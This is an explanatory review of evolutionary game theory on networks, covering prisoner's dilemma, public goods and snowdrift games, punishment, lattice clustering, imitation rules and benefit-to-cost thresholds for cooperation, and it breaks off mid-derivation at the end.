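# How network structure and local clustering affect cooperation and punishment in evolutionary games

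## The games, the networks and the imitation rules

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread through a population when each behaviour's success depends on what everyone else is doing. Szabó and Fáth's *Evolutionary games on graphs* dates the field's real beginning to two books of the early 1980s, John Maynard Smith's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* and Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*. The players in these models do very little reasoning. Each has a strategy and collects a payoff, and occasionally one copies a player who did better. The copying represents reproduction in biology and learning in the social sciences.

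Much of the field concerns games between cooperators, who pay a cost that benefits others, and defectors, who take the benefit without paying. Defectors save the cost, so one would expect them to take over if players copy success. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that cooperators can survive when players sit on a grid and deal only with their neighbours, and researchers have since tried many other patterns of links. Some also let cooperators pay to fine defectors, which raises the question of why anyone would pay when others could do it instead.

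### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get R each and two defectors get P each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S, because each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators.

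Work on networks usually reduces the four payoffs to one adjustable number. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026), for instance, sets R = 1 and S = P = 0 and varies T from 1 to 2. A cooperator then earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour and a defector earns T. Nobody earns anything from a defector, which makes this a borderline case of the prisoner's dilemma. Players play with every neighbour and add up the results. With three cooperating neighbours, one defecting neighbour and T = 1.5, a defector earns 4.5 and a cooperator earns 3.

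The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of G players puts either 1 or nothing into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by the synergy factor r and shared equally among all G players, whether or not they contributed. Take a group of five with r = 3. If three players contribute, the pot grows from 3 to 9 and everyone receives 1.8. The three contributors net 0.8 after subtracting the 1 they put in, while the two defectors net 1.8. The table gives one player's payoff for either choice, depending on what the other four do.

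| Cooperators among the other four | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

In every row, a player earns 0.4 more by defecting, because a contributed unit returns only r/G = 3/5 of itself to its contributor. Still, five cooperators earn 2 each, while five defectors earn nothing.

The simplest assumption about who meets whom is a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Szabó and Fáth describe two ways to get one: link every player to every other, or draw new partners at random in each round. Cooperators and defectors then face the same mix of co-players on average, so a cooperator's average payoff minus a defector's is exactly r/G − 1. Defectors therefore take over when r is below G, and cooperators do when r is above G. Perc, Jordan and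 colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, measure the effects of structure against this threshold, r = G. When links are fixed, cooperators may have more cooperative neighbours than defectors have, and can then survive with r well below G.

In the standard version of the group game on a network, every player forms a group with their neighbours. If everyone has four neighbours, each player belongs to five groups of five, one centred on the player and one on each neighbour, and the player's payoff is the sum over all five. On a square grid, that payoff therefore depends on twelve other players, eight of whom are not direct neighbours. Two neighbours of the same player also meet in that player's group, even if they have no link to each other.

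### Punishment and who pays for it

Punishing cooperators contribute to the pot and also pay to fine defectors. With peer punishment, they pay only when their group contains a defector. In the version that Perc and colleagues review, each punisher takes β/(G − 1) from each defector in the group and pays γ/(G − 1) for each defector fined. A defector loses the full fine β if everyone else in the group is a punisher, and a punisher pays the full cost γ if everyone else is a defector.

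Suppose a group of five with r = 3 contains two punishing cooperators, two ordinary cooperators and a defector, and let β = 3 and γ = 1. Everyone's share of the pot is 2.4. The defector pays two fines of 0.75 and keeps 0.9. Each punisher has 1.4 after contributing and 1.15 after paying to punish. The punishment works in the sense that the defector earns less than anyone else and would have earned 2 by contributing. But the two cooperators who did not punish earn the most, 1.4 each. They are second-order free riders because they benefit from the fines without paying to impose them.

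If players copy success, cooperators who do not punish replace the punishers they need to survive. In a group of four ordinary cooperators and one defector, the defector then earns 2.4 and each cooperator earns 1.4. *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) therefore argues that adding costly punishers to a well-mixed population does not change the outcome in any important way, and defectors still spread when r is below G.

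Getting punishment started is even harder. With the same numbers, a single punisher among four defectors gets a payoff of −1.4, while each defector is fined once and gets −0.15.

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *The Emergence of Altruistic Punishment*, modelled a well-mixed population in which players mostly copy the successful and occasionally switch strategy at random. When everybody had to take part in the game, defectors dominated about 90 percent of the time. Frequent random switching helped punishers because it kept supplying defectors to fine, which made punishers harder for free riders to undermine. Punishers could also dominate under weak selection, where payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom, provided that 3(G − r) < G(G − 1)(β − γ). For groups of five (G = 5) and r = 3, the fine β must exceed the cost γ by more than 0.3. Under strong selection, defectors always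 won this compulsory game. Hauert and colleagues proposed letting players sit the game out for a small fixed income, and with that option punishers dominated more than 80 percent of the time.

Hauert had already concluded in an online tutorial, *Reward & Punishment* (2005), that punishment cannot establish lasting cooperation without another mechanism, such as reputation or limited local interactions. Local interactions help only if punishers and non-punishers end up in separate places, so that they rarely compete directly.

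In pool punishment, punishers pay γ into a sanctioning fund in advance, whether or not anyone defects. A defector pays the fine β if the group contains at least one contributor to the fund. In a group without defectors, a peer punisher earns exactly as much as an ordinary cooperator. A pool punisher always earns less, because ordinary cooperators free-ride by not contributing to the fund.

In antisocial punishment, defectors punish cooperators. Defectors who fine other defectors are also common in this literature, but that is a separate case.

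The symbol β means different things in different papers, so the values at which punishers win cannot be compared directly. Hauert and colleagues subtract the full β from a defector's payoff for every punisher in the group. Perc and colleagues divide β by G − 1, and Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, divide it by the number of neighbours, which is equivalent. With β = 1, a defector facing three punishers in a group of five loses 3 under the undivided rule and 0.75 under the divided rule. Under pool punishment it loses 1, however many punishers there are. On a lattice, these losses add up over all five groups the defector belongs to.

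### Networks

A network is a set of players and the links between them, and a player's degree is their number of links. On a square lattice, players occupy the points of a grid, and each is linked either to the four nearest players or to those four and the four diagonal ones. Modellers usually join opposite edges of the grid so that no player is on a border. On a triangular lattice, each player has six neighbours.

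A player's clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. It can differ between players with the same degree. If Ada is linked to Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve, her four neighbours form six pairs. If only Ben and Cleo, and Dan and Eve, are linked, Ada's coefficient is 2/6, or 1/3. The network's coefficient is the average over all players. Each linked pair of neighbours forms a triangle with the player, so a network with a high coefficient has many triangles.

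A player's local clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. On the kagomé lattice, a pattern of triangles that touch at their corners, each player has four neighbours and two of the six possible pairs are linked, which gives 1/3. On the triangular lattice, the six neighbours form a closed ring with six links out of 15 possible pairs, or 2/5. The eight-neighbour square lattice has 12 linked pairs out of 28, or 3/7. The four-neighbour square lattice has none, because neighbours such as the player above and the player to the right are diagonal to each other, and diagonal players aren't linked.

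| Network | Links per player | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Square lattice, nearest neighbours | 4 | 0 |
| Square lattice with diagonals | 8 | 3/7 |
| Triangular lattice | 6 | 2/5 |
| Kagomé lattice | 4 | 1/3 |
| Random regular graph | same for all | close to 0 if large |
| Scale-free network, basic growth rule | few for most, very many for hubs | close to 0 if large |

In a random regular graph every player has the same degree, but the links are random. Triangles and other short loops become extremely rare as the network grows, so a player's surroundings look like a branching tree. This makes the graph a natural control for the lattice. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* compares an eight-neighbour lattice of 10,000 players with a random regular graph of the same size and degree, so a difference in outcome cannot come from the number of neighbours. It could still come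 from something other than triangles, because random links also shorten the paths between distant players. Szabó and Fáth caution that many ways of randomising a network change several of its features at once. For the group game, *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026) uses the same kind of graph. Each group consists of a player and their k neighbours, so the group size is G = k + 1.

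People in real social networks rarely all have the same number of links. In a scale-free network, most players have few links and a handful of hubs have very many. The best-known method for building one, by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, adds players one at a time and links each newcomer to existing players with a probability proportional to the number of links they already have. Early players therefore tend to gain the most links. The number of players with z links falls roughly as 1/z³, so about one-eighth as many players have twenty links as have ten. This method produces few triangles. A variant links each newcomer to both ends of a randomly chosen link, which closes at least one triangle and gives a clustering coefficient of about 0.5 with similar hubs. Researchers can use the two methods to study hubs with many triangles or with few.

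A multilayer network consists of two or more networks joined through shared players or linked payoffs. For example, the same people may deal with one set of partners at work and another among friends, and success in one setting affects their standing in the other. Szabó and Fáth describe a closely related structure, in which one graph determines who plays with whom and another determines who learns from whom.

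### Copying a neighbour

Two imitation rules recur in this literature. Under unconditional imitation, each player copies the strategy of the neighbour with the highest payoff, provided that this payoff is strictly higher than the player's own. A cooperator who earned 3 and whose neighbours earned 2, 3, 4 and 5 copies the neighbour who earned 5. If no neighbour had earned more than 3, the cooperator would keep its strategy. The rule is deterministic, so, as *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) notes, a boundary between two strategies advances by one link in every time step.

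The Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics, brings in error. A player y compares payoffs with one randomly chosen neighbour x and copies x's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(P_y − P_x)/K]),

where P_x and P_y are the two payoffs and K is the noise. Let K = 0.5, the value that Helbing and colleagues use in the phase diagrams of *Punish, but not too hard*. If x earned 1 more than y, the exponent is −2 and y copies x with probability 0.88. If x earned 1 less, y still copies x with probability 0.12. At equal payoffs the probability is one half. As K approaches zero, y copies only players who did better, and as K grows very large the decision becomes a coin toss. Perc and colleagues interpret the noise as mistakes, poor information or outside influences on judgement. Since K is measured in units of payoff, its effect also depends on how payoffs are added up: the same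 K is a weaker disturbance when players total five games than when they count one.

The rules also differ in timing. Unconditional imitation is usually synchronous, with all players updating at once. Simulations with the Fermi rule usually update players at random. The computer picks a player and a neighbour at random, works out both payoffs, and lets one copy the other with the Fermi probability. On a lattice with N players, N repetitions make up one Monte Carlo step, which gives each player one chance to change strategy on average. Because the picks are random, about 37 percent of players get no chance in a given step and others get two or more. Szabó and Fáth report that synchronous and random updating produce fundamentally different spatial patterns.

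### Reading the results

A simulation runs until the shares of the strategies stop changing on average. Repeating this for many values of parameters such as the fine and the cost gives a phase diagram, a map of which strategies survive at which values. Perc and colleagues describe runs on lattices from 400 to 7,200 players wide that lasted between a thousand and a million Monte Carlo steps, and they warn that small lattices can give wrong answers when three or more strategies compete. Some combinations of strategies are stable once they exist but take a long time to form, and on a small lattice one strategy may die out before the combination has appeared anywhere.

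A phase diagram has two kinds of border. At one kind, a continuous transition, the share of a strategy shrinks smoothly to zero as a parameter approaches its critical value. Cooperators disappear this way in the public goods game on the four-neighbour lattice as r falls towards 3.74. Perc and colleagues find that at most continuous transitions in these models, the vanishing share is proportional to the distance from the critical value raised to the power 0.584, so halving the distance cuts the share by about a third.

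At a discontinuous transition, the population jumps from one mixture of strategies to another even though no strategy was close to dying out. Perc and colleagues give an example from a game in which players may also abstain for a small sure payoff. On one half of a lattice, they let defectors, cooperators and abstainers settle into a stable mixture. On the other half, they did this with defectors, cooperators and two types of tolerant player, who contribute unless the group contains too many defectors. They then removed the border between the halves. The mixture with abstainers took over the whole lattice at r = 2.80, and the mixture with tolerant players took over at r = 2.81.

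## How clusters of cooperators survive on a lattice

In Nowak and May's 1992 model, players on a square grid played the prisoner's dilemma with their eight surrounding neighbors and updated their strategies by unconditional imitation. They had no memory and could not choose their partners, so they could not reward cooperators or avoid defectors. Cooperators still survived because those in clusters earned enough from one another to offset losses to defectors at the edges.

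Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, note that Nowak and May ran the model with and without self-play, in which each player also plays against itself. Self-play gives a cooperator one extra point and a defector nothing, so it shifts the thresholds in cooperators' favour. Results with self-play are easy to confuse with results without it.

### A block of nine cooperators

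In this example, a 3 by 3 block of cooperators is surrounded by defectors. Players do not play against themselves, and the payoffs are the usual R = 1 and S = P = 0. The grid shows the total payoff of each player in and around the block, with cooperators in bold.

| T | 2T | 3T | 2T | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2T | **3** | **5** | **3** | 2T |
| 3T | **5** | **8** | **5** | 3T |
| 2T | **3** | **5** | **3** | 2T |
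| T | 2T | 3T | 2T | T |

The player in the centre of a 3×3 block of cooperators has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8. Players in the middle of a side earn 5 and corner players earn 3. The best-placed defectors face the middle of a side, where they touch three cooperators and earn 3T.

If T is below 5/3, the cooperator in the middle of each side earns more (5) than any defector nearby (at most 3T). Every defector along that side neighbours this cooperator and copies it, so the block grows by a row on each side. Below T = 3/2, the four defectors at the diagonal corners also switch, and the 3 by 3 block becomes 5 by 5 in a single step.

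When T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the block neither grows nor shrinks. Defectors no longer have a cooperating neighbour who earns more than the highest-earning defector nearby, so none of them switch. The cooperators don't switch either, because the centre player earns more than any defector and the other cooperators are all next to it. At T = 1.7, for example, a corner player earns 3 and has a defecting neighbour who earns 5.1, but it keeps cooperating because the centre player earns 8.

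When T is above 8/3, the defectors facing the sides earn more than 8. All eight outer cooperators copy them in one step, and the centre player, now alone and earning nothing, defects in the next. This range lies outside the prisoner's dilemma as many authors define it. Szabó and Tőke require 2R > T + S, which here means T < 2, so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

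Smaller blocks are more vulnerable because they have no protected centre. In a 2 by 2 block, each cooperator earns 3 and the best-placed defectors earn 2T, so all four cooperators switch to defection at once when T is above 3/2. Stray cooperators nearby can also destroy a 3 by 3 block, because they raise the earnings of the defectors around it. At T = 1.7, a defector who touches three members of the block and two strays earns 8.5, which is more than the centre player earns.

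### Why cooperation collapses near T = 5/3

In *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, Jose Segovia-Martin measured how often such blocks form on the eight-neighbour lattice and on its random regular counterpart, each with 10,000 players and no self-play. Half of the players, chosen at random, began as cooperators, and everyone then used unconditional imitation for about 100 steps. Segovia-Martin ran each setting 1,000 times on each network and recorded who was cooperating at the end.

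| T | Cooperators on the lattice | Cooperators on the random regular graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 94% | 92% |
| 1.15 | 88% | 64% |
| 1.30 | 90% | 43% |
| 1.45 | 88% | 19% |
| 1.50 | 90% | 7% |
| 1.55 | 88% | 0.3% |
| 1.60 | 43% | 0.2% |
| 1.65 | 21% | 0.3% |
| 1.67 | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 1.80 | 0.005% | 0.4% |

On the lattice, cooperation stays high until T is above 1.55 and has almost vanished by 1.67. It never reaches 100 percent even at T = 1, because thin lines of defectors persist between the groups of cooperators.

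The lattice results change in steps as T rises. A cooperator's payoff is a whole number from 0 to 8 and a defector's is a whole multiple of T, so raising T changes nothing until some multiple of T exceeds another whole number in that range. The runs at T = 1.65 and 1.66 therefore gave identical averages, and the runs at 1.67, 1.68 and 1.70 also matched one another. The collapse has two such steps, at T = 8/5 and T = 5/3.

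When T was above 5/3, the only groups of cooperators left on the lattice were full rectangles at least three players wide. At T = 1.67, about 77 percent of them were 3 by 3 blocks and 19 percent were 3 by 4. They were rare, averaging about one block for every four or five runs.

Segovia-Martin argues that cooperation collapses because too few groups of cooperators start to grow, even though compact blocks remain stable. Below T = 1.6, many irregular and compact shapes can grow, and a random start produces plenty of them. From about 1.6, these shapes stop growing or fall apart. The 3 by 3 and 3 by 4 rectangles still grow for T up to 5/3 and remain stable far beyond it, but a random start seldom produces one. Segovia-Martin estimates that the density of seeds that can grow falls about a hundredfold, so the cooperators don't fill the lattice in the time available.

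This explanation is convincing for T above 5/3, where blocks are stable but almost none exist, and less complete for T between 8/5 and 5/3. Under unconditional imitation, a block's straight edge either advances one row per step or stays put, however small the payoff difference, and the identical results at T = 1.65 and T = 1.66 support this. Segovia-Martin instead treats 5 − 3T as the speed at which the edge advances, which would make growth slow as T approaches 5/3.

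Defectors also start to win at corners in this range. A defector in a notch that touches five cooperators earns 5T, which exceeds 8 once T is above 8/5, and every cooperator next to it then defects. Cooperators therefore advance along straight edges, while defectors advance where the edge is ragged. Szabó and Tőke describe the same pattern in Nowak and May's version with self-play, where it occurs for T between 9/5 and 2. Segovia-Martin's runs averaged 21 percent here, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The spread would be about that large if three runs in ten lost all their cooperators and the rest settled near 30 percent. In that case, both a shortage of seeds and losses at ragged edges would play a part.

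On the random regular graph, cooperation fails at a much lower T. It falls from 92 percent at T = 1.10 to 64 percent at 1.15 and 7 percent at 1.50. The graph has too few triangles for blocks to form. The groups that last are stars, each made up of a cooperating hub and its eight cooperating neighbours. The hub earns 8. Each neighbour earns only 1, from the hub, but keeps cooperating as long as T is below 8, because the defectors next to it earn T, which is less than the hub earns.

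A complete star is very stable but doesn't grow, because the defectors around it border only its outer players, who earn 1. By contrast, defectors beside a lattice block border side players who earn 5.

Stars are also hard to complete. Suppose a hub has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. A defecting neighbour whose only cooperating contact is the hub earns T and will switch to cooperation. If that neighbour has a second cooperating contact, it earns 2T, and it no longer switches once T reaches 1.5. In a random start most players have several cooperating neighbours, so most stars stop growing and later disappear.

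Above T = 5/3, the random graph nevertheless has more cooperators than the lattice, about 40 in 10,000 compared with two. Completed stars and pairs of joined stars appeared two or three times per run. Both kinds of survivor contain at least one cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate. Segovia-Martin suggests that this holds for any network in which everyone has the same number of links, but the simulations cover only networks in which everyone has eight links.

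### Copying with errors

Unconditional imitation makes edges sharper than they are likely to be among real people or animals. Szabó and Tőke instead used the Fermi rule, with players who had four neighbours and also played against themselves. With noise K = 0.1, cooperators survived up to T = 1.847. With K = 0.5, they survived up to T = 1.664 and eliminated the defectors below T = 1.269.

Noise helps cooperators when the temptation to defect, T, is low. A lone defector among cooperators earns the most on the lattice, so a neighbour soon copies it. The two defectors then reduce each other's earnings, and if T is below 4/3, one of them soon goes back to cooperating. Small groups of defectors therefore wander at random, and some merge or die out. In the deterministic model, the same groups stay in place indefinitely. Noise lets cooperators eliminate them, and the result no longer depends on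 the players' initial arrangement.

At high temptation, noise hurts cooperators. In the version with eight neighbours and self-play, some cooperators survive up to T = 2 in the deterministic model. Szabó and Tőke found that with noise, cooperators died out before T reached 1.4 at all three noise levels they tried, including K = 0.02. Cooperators in the deterministic model depend on advancing along the straight edges of their clusters, and random copying makes those edges ragged.

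Christoph Hauert's online simulator EvoLudo shows how clusters of cooperators survive on a lattice. The simulation starts with a broad, straight stripe of cooperators among defectors, with the cost of cooperating set almost as high as it can be for cooperators to survive. Defectors cannot break into the straight edge, and cooperators begin to spread outwards, but they spread unevenly and defectors enter through the gaps. The stripe breaks up into compact clusters that drift around. Growing clusters tend to split in two, and shrinking ones tend to vanish.

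Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, placed small squares of cooperators on a lattice of defectors with eight neighbours each. They used a stricter prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator loses something when it meets a defector. Below about u = 0.06, where u is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the other player, the cooperators spread as one connected cluster. Above that they split into compact pieces, and beyond about 0.15 every invasion failed. Close to this limit, cooperators needed a cluster of about 60 to survive, far more than the nine in Nowak and May's setting.

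The best level of noise depends on the lattice. In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki studied a lattice where each player has four neighbours and does not play against itself. Cooperators tolerated the most temptation at a noise level K of about 0.32. As K approached zero or became very large, the highest temptation T they could tolerate fell to 1, which is no real temptation. Cooperation on this lattice therefore requires occasional mistakes, but lattices with connected triangles behave differently.

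### Groups of five

The same mechanism operates in the public goods game. On the four-neighbour square lattice with K = 0.5, Helbing and colleagues report that cooperators survive when r is above 3.74 and eliminate defectors when r is above 5.49. The threshold in a well-mixed population is r = 5, so the lattice lets cooperators survive at a lower r but requires a higher r for them to take over completely.

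To see why cooperators survive when r is below 5, suppose they fill one half of the lattice and defectors fill the other, with a straight border between them, and let r = 4. A cooperator on the border belongs to five groups. One has five cooperators, three have four, and the group centred on the defector opposite has only one. After contributing 1 to each group, the cooperator earns a total of 9.4. The defector opposite contributes nothing and is in one group with four cooperators, three groups with one and one group with none, so it earns 5.6. On a straight border cooperators earn more whenever r is above about 2.3, but real borders are ragged, which raises the threshold for survival to 3.74.

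The threshold of 5.49 looks odder, because everyone would gain by cooperating when r is above 5, whatever the others did. Defectors still survive because players copy whoever earns more and do not work out what they would earn by switching.

In any group, a defector earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator because it keeps the unit that a cooperator contributes. Two neighbours on this lattice share two groups, so a defector earns 2 more than a cooperating neighbour before counting their other groups.

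Suppose one defector is in a lattice of cooperators and r = 5.2. Each of the defector's five groups has four contributors, so the defector earns 20.8, but it would earn 21 if it cooperated. Its cooperating neighbours earn 18.9 each, because they contribute to every group and two of their groups contain the defector. A neighbour that compares itself with the defector at K = 0.5 will copy it about 98 percent of the time, and both will then earn less than if everyone had cooperated.

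A lone defector keeps this advantage over its neighbours until r reaches about 8.3. Cooperators take over well before that, because defectors who cluster lower the payoffs from their own groups. When one neighbour copies the defector in the example, the defector's payoff falls from 20.8 to 18.7, while cooperators farther away still earn 21.

Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, notes that defectors can get higher payoffs than cooperators in every mixed group, even where each individual would gain by cooperating. He adds that when neighbours compete directly, a cooperator has already helped to raise its rival's payoff. This is a drawback of local interaction, because the neighbours who receive a cooperator's contributions are also the players who may replace it.

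Group size changes both thresholds. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, compared games played in pairs with games played in groups of five on the same lattice. In groups of five, cooperators survived at a lower r/G but needed a slightly higher r/G to eliminate defectors. Cooperators in pairs did best at an intermediate noise level K, whereas in groups of five the r they needed to survive kept falling as K approached zero. Szolnoki and colleagues attribute this to shared groups, which bring together players who have no direct link, and they found the same change on a random regular graph with four links per player.

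### The snowdrift game

In 2004 Hauert and Michael Doebeli used the snowdrift game to publish a counterexample to the idea that spatial structure generally helps cooperation. Hauert (2004), in *Cooperation in structured populations*, describes two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift, each of whom can shovel or stay in the car. Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the road costs c in total, which is less than b. If both shovel, they split the work and each gets b − c/2. If only one does, that driver gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither does, both get nothing.

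If b = 4 and c = 2, two cooperators earn 3 each, while a lone shoveller earns 2 and the driver who stays in the car earns 4. A player does better by defecting against a cooperator but by cooperating with a defector, because two defectors earn nothing. In a well-mixed population, the rarer type does better, so the two types settle into a stable mixture in which the share of cooperators is 1 − c/(2b − c), or two-thirds in this example. If c is greater than b, the lone shoveller loses and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, which Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, call the blizzard game.

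Cooperators survive in the Snowdrift game even in a well-mixed population. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, report that a lattice raises their numbers further only when the cost is small. Fu and colleagues later gave figures for a lattice with eight neighbours per player, using v for the ratio c/(2b − c). Below v = 0.1 nearly everyone cooperates. Between 0.1 and 0.78 the share of cooperators is lower than in a well-mixed population, often by more than ten percentage points. Above 0.78 there are none, although a well-mixed population would still have up to 22 percent.

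The value 0.78 comes from comparing the payoff of a single cooperator with that of the defectors around it. Fu and colleagues rescale the game so that two cooperators each get 1, a cooperator gets 1 − v from each defector, and a defector gets 1 + v from each cooperator. A single cooperator among defectors earns 8(1 − v) from its eight neighbors, and each of those neighbors earns 1 + v. These payoffs are equal at v = 7/9, or about 0.78. Below that value even a single cooperator can survive, and the size of the starting group makes no difference.

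This ability to live alone also prevents compact clusters. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gets a zero or negative payoff from a defector, so only cooperators with many cooperating neighbours survive. In the snowdrift game, players do well next to players of the other type, and cooperators grow into the defectors' territory in thin branches. Defectors then enter the spaces between the branches, where they touch many cooperators and earn high payoffs. In EvoLudo's stripe experiment with this game, cooperators spread outwards at first, but defectors later reduce the stripe to a skeleton.

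Fu and colleagues measured the shape of the clusters by subtracting cooperators' links to defectors from their links to other cooperators and dividing by the total. Each link between two cooperators counts twice, once from each end. For an isolated 3 by 3 block the result is (40 − 32)/72, or about 0.11. In the prisoner's dilemma the average was always above 0.5, which means that cooperators met at least three times as many cooperators as defectors. In the snowdrift game it fell below zero at about v = 0.32, and beyond that point cooperators mostly met defectors, which works against cooperation.

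Critics answered that Hauert and Doebeli's result depends on how players copy one another. *Evolutionary game theory* reports that Timothy Killingback and Doebeli had earlier found the opposite in the Hawk-Dove game, which has the same payoff structure as the snowdrift game. It attributes the difference to the update rule, based on its own comparison. When the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game used the same rule, spatial structure affected them similarly, raising cooperation at low T and lowering it at high T. This contradicts Hauert and Doebeli's claim that the effect hardly depends on the rule.

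The direction in which a border between cooperators and defectors moves can depend on the update rule. When v = 0.4, a defector at an inner corner of a large area of cooperators, where it touches five of them, earns 7. The five cooperators earn 6.8, 6.8, 7.2, 7.2 and 7.6. Under unconditional imitation, the defector copies the cooperator who earns 7.6, and none of the five defects, because each has a cooperating neighbour who earns 8. If players instead compare themselves with one random neighbour, the two cooperators who earn 6.8 may copy the defector.

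The criticism also applies to the prisoner's dilemma. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) tested lattices across a wide range of T and S and found that their benefit in the prisoner's dilemma practically disappears under rules other than unconditional imitation. Spatial structure helped more reliably in coordination games, where each player does best by matching the other. Doebeli and Hauert, by contrast, call cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma a robust phenomenon. The two positions are partly compatible, because cooperators survive under many rules, but with probabilistic copying they do so only in a small part of the range. In the simulations by Fu and colleagues, for example, they survive only when u is below 0.15.

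Hauert's side has tested several variations. EvoLudo reports the same qualitative outcome with simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating and on square, triangular and hexagonal lattices, and Fu and colleagues report that their results hold under the Fermi rule. But all of these tests use probabilistic copying, so they don't address the objection about unconditional imitation. Hauert's own results also show that timing can matter. When each player cooperates with some probability instead of always or never, a lattice raises cooperation in the snowdrift game if players update one at a time and lowers it if they all update together. In 2006 he wrote that the size of the effects is quite sensitive to the update mechanism, and that space may help cooperation in snowdrift games but often harms it.

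## The number of neighbours and the benefit-to-cost threshold

A simulation covers one network and one set of payoffs at a time. For some models, researchers can instead calculate how large the benefit of cooperating must be, relative to its cost, for cooperators to do better than chance. This calculation relies on the strong assumption that payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom.

Most of these calculations use the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour, and that neighbour receives a larger benefit b. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which a player saves c by defecting, whatever the other player does.

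*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) combines this game with death-birth updating. At each step a random player dies, and the neighbours compete for the empty place with chances proportional to their fitness. In social terms, a random player copies a neighbour's strategy and is more likely to copy neighbours who did well. The player's own payoff has no influence.

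Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the strength of selection, and selection is weak when w is close to zero. With w = 0.01, a neighbour who earned 5 has fitness 1.04 and one who earned nothing has 0.99, so a player choosing between these two copies the richer one 51 percent of the time. Ohtsuki and colleagues justify assuming weak selection by noting that the game is only one of many things that affect fitness.

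No new strategies arise in the model, so eventually everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Suppose a single cooperator appears at a random place among N − 1 defectors. If payoffs had no effect, cooperation would take over with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if the actual probability is higher than that. In a population of 100, a 1.2 percent chance is enough.

### One extra cooperating neighbour

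Suppose every player has k neighbours, one player has just died, and a cooperator and a defector next to the empty place compete for it. Both received the same benefit from the dead player, so any difference in the benefits they received depends on how many cooperators each has among its other k − 1 neighbours.

The threshold comes from counting links between cooperators. When a cooperator replaces a defector, the newcomer is linked to the cooperator it copied and to any cooperators among the other k − 1 neighbours. When a defector replaces a cooperator, the copied neighbour is a defector, so the only links lost are those to cooperators among the other k − 1. Under weak selection both replacements happen almost equally often, so the number of links between cooperators can stay constant only if a cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among k − 1 neighbours than a defector has.

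The competing cooperator thus receives b more than the defector and pays kc that the defector does not pay. It has the advantage if b − kc is positive, which gives the rule

b/c > k.

With four neighbours, a cooperator who bears a cost of 1 per neighbour must give each a benefit of more than 4 for cooperation to be favoured. A cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has, and the benefit from that neighbour must exceed the cooperator's total cost. Having fewer neighbours lowers the total cost, which makes cooperation easier.

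This derivation uses pair approximation, which tracks neighbouring pairs and ignores larger patterns. It is exact only on an infinite tree, which has no loops. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked it with a million simulation runs per setting on rings, lattices, random regular graphs and scale-free networks. The predictions matched the simulations well, but somewhat less well on networks where individuals have unequal numbers of links. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) calls the original calculation "clever, but nonrigorous" and treats the problem exactly.

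For a population of N players who all have k equally strong links, the exact threshold is

(b/c)* = (N − 2) / (N/k − 2).

With N = 100 and k = 4, the benefit-to-cost threshold is 98/23, or about 4.26. The correction to the simple rule matters much only when k is a large fraction of N.

| Neighbours per player | N = 100 | N = 500 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.05 | 4.00 |
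| 8 | 9.33 | 8.23 | 8.01 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 10.38 | 10.02 |

The clustering coefficient does not appear in the formula, so a square lattice, a kagomé lattice and a random regular graph with four links per player and the same N have the same threshold, although the kagomé lattice has far more triangles. By contrast, the eight-neighbour lattice and its random counterpart gave very different results in Segovia-Martin's simulations with unconditional imitation.

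According to *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016), the threshold on a large network is close to k regardless of how many cooperators there are at the start or where they are, although their chance of taking over usually depends on their positions.

### Tracing strategies back to a common source

Outside the laboratory, people and animals differ in the number and strength of their links. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) derives the weak-selection threshold for every such network, using a method from genetics that follows lineages backwards in time.

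Each player copied its strategy from a neighbour, who had copied it from another neighbour, and so on. Traced backwards, a strategy's history is a random walk along the links. The histories of two players eventually meet at a common source, and the coalescence time is the average number of steps until they meet. Players with a short coalescence time are likely to have the same strategy.

Let t1 be the average coalescence time between the two ends of a one-step walk, that is, between neighbours. Let t2 and t3 be the times for the ends of two-step and three-step walks. The threshold is

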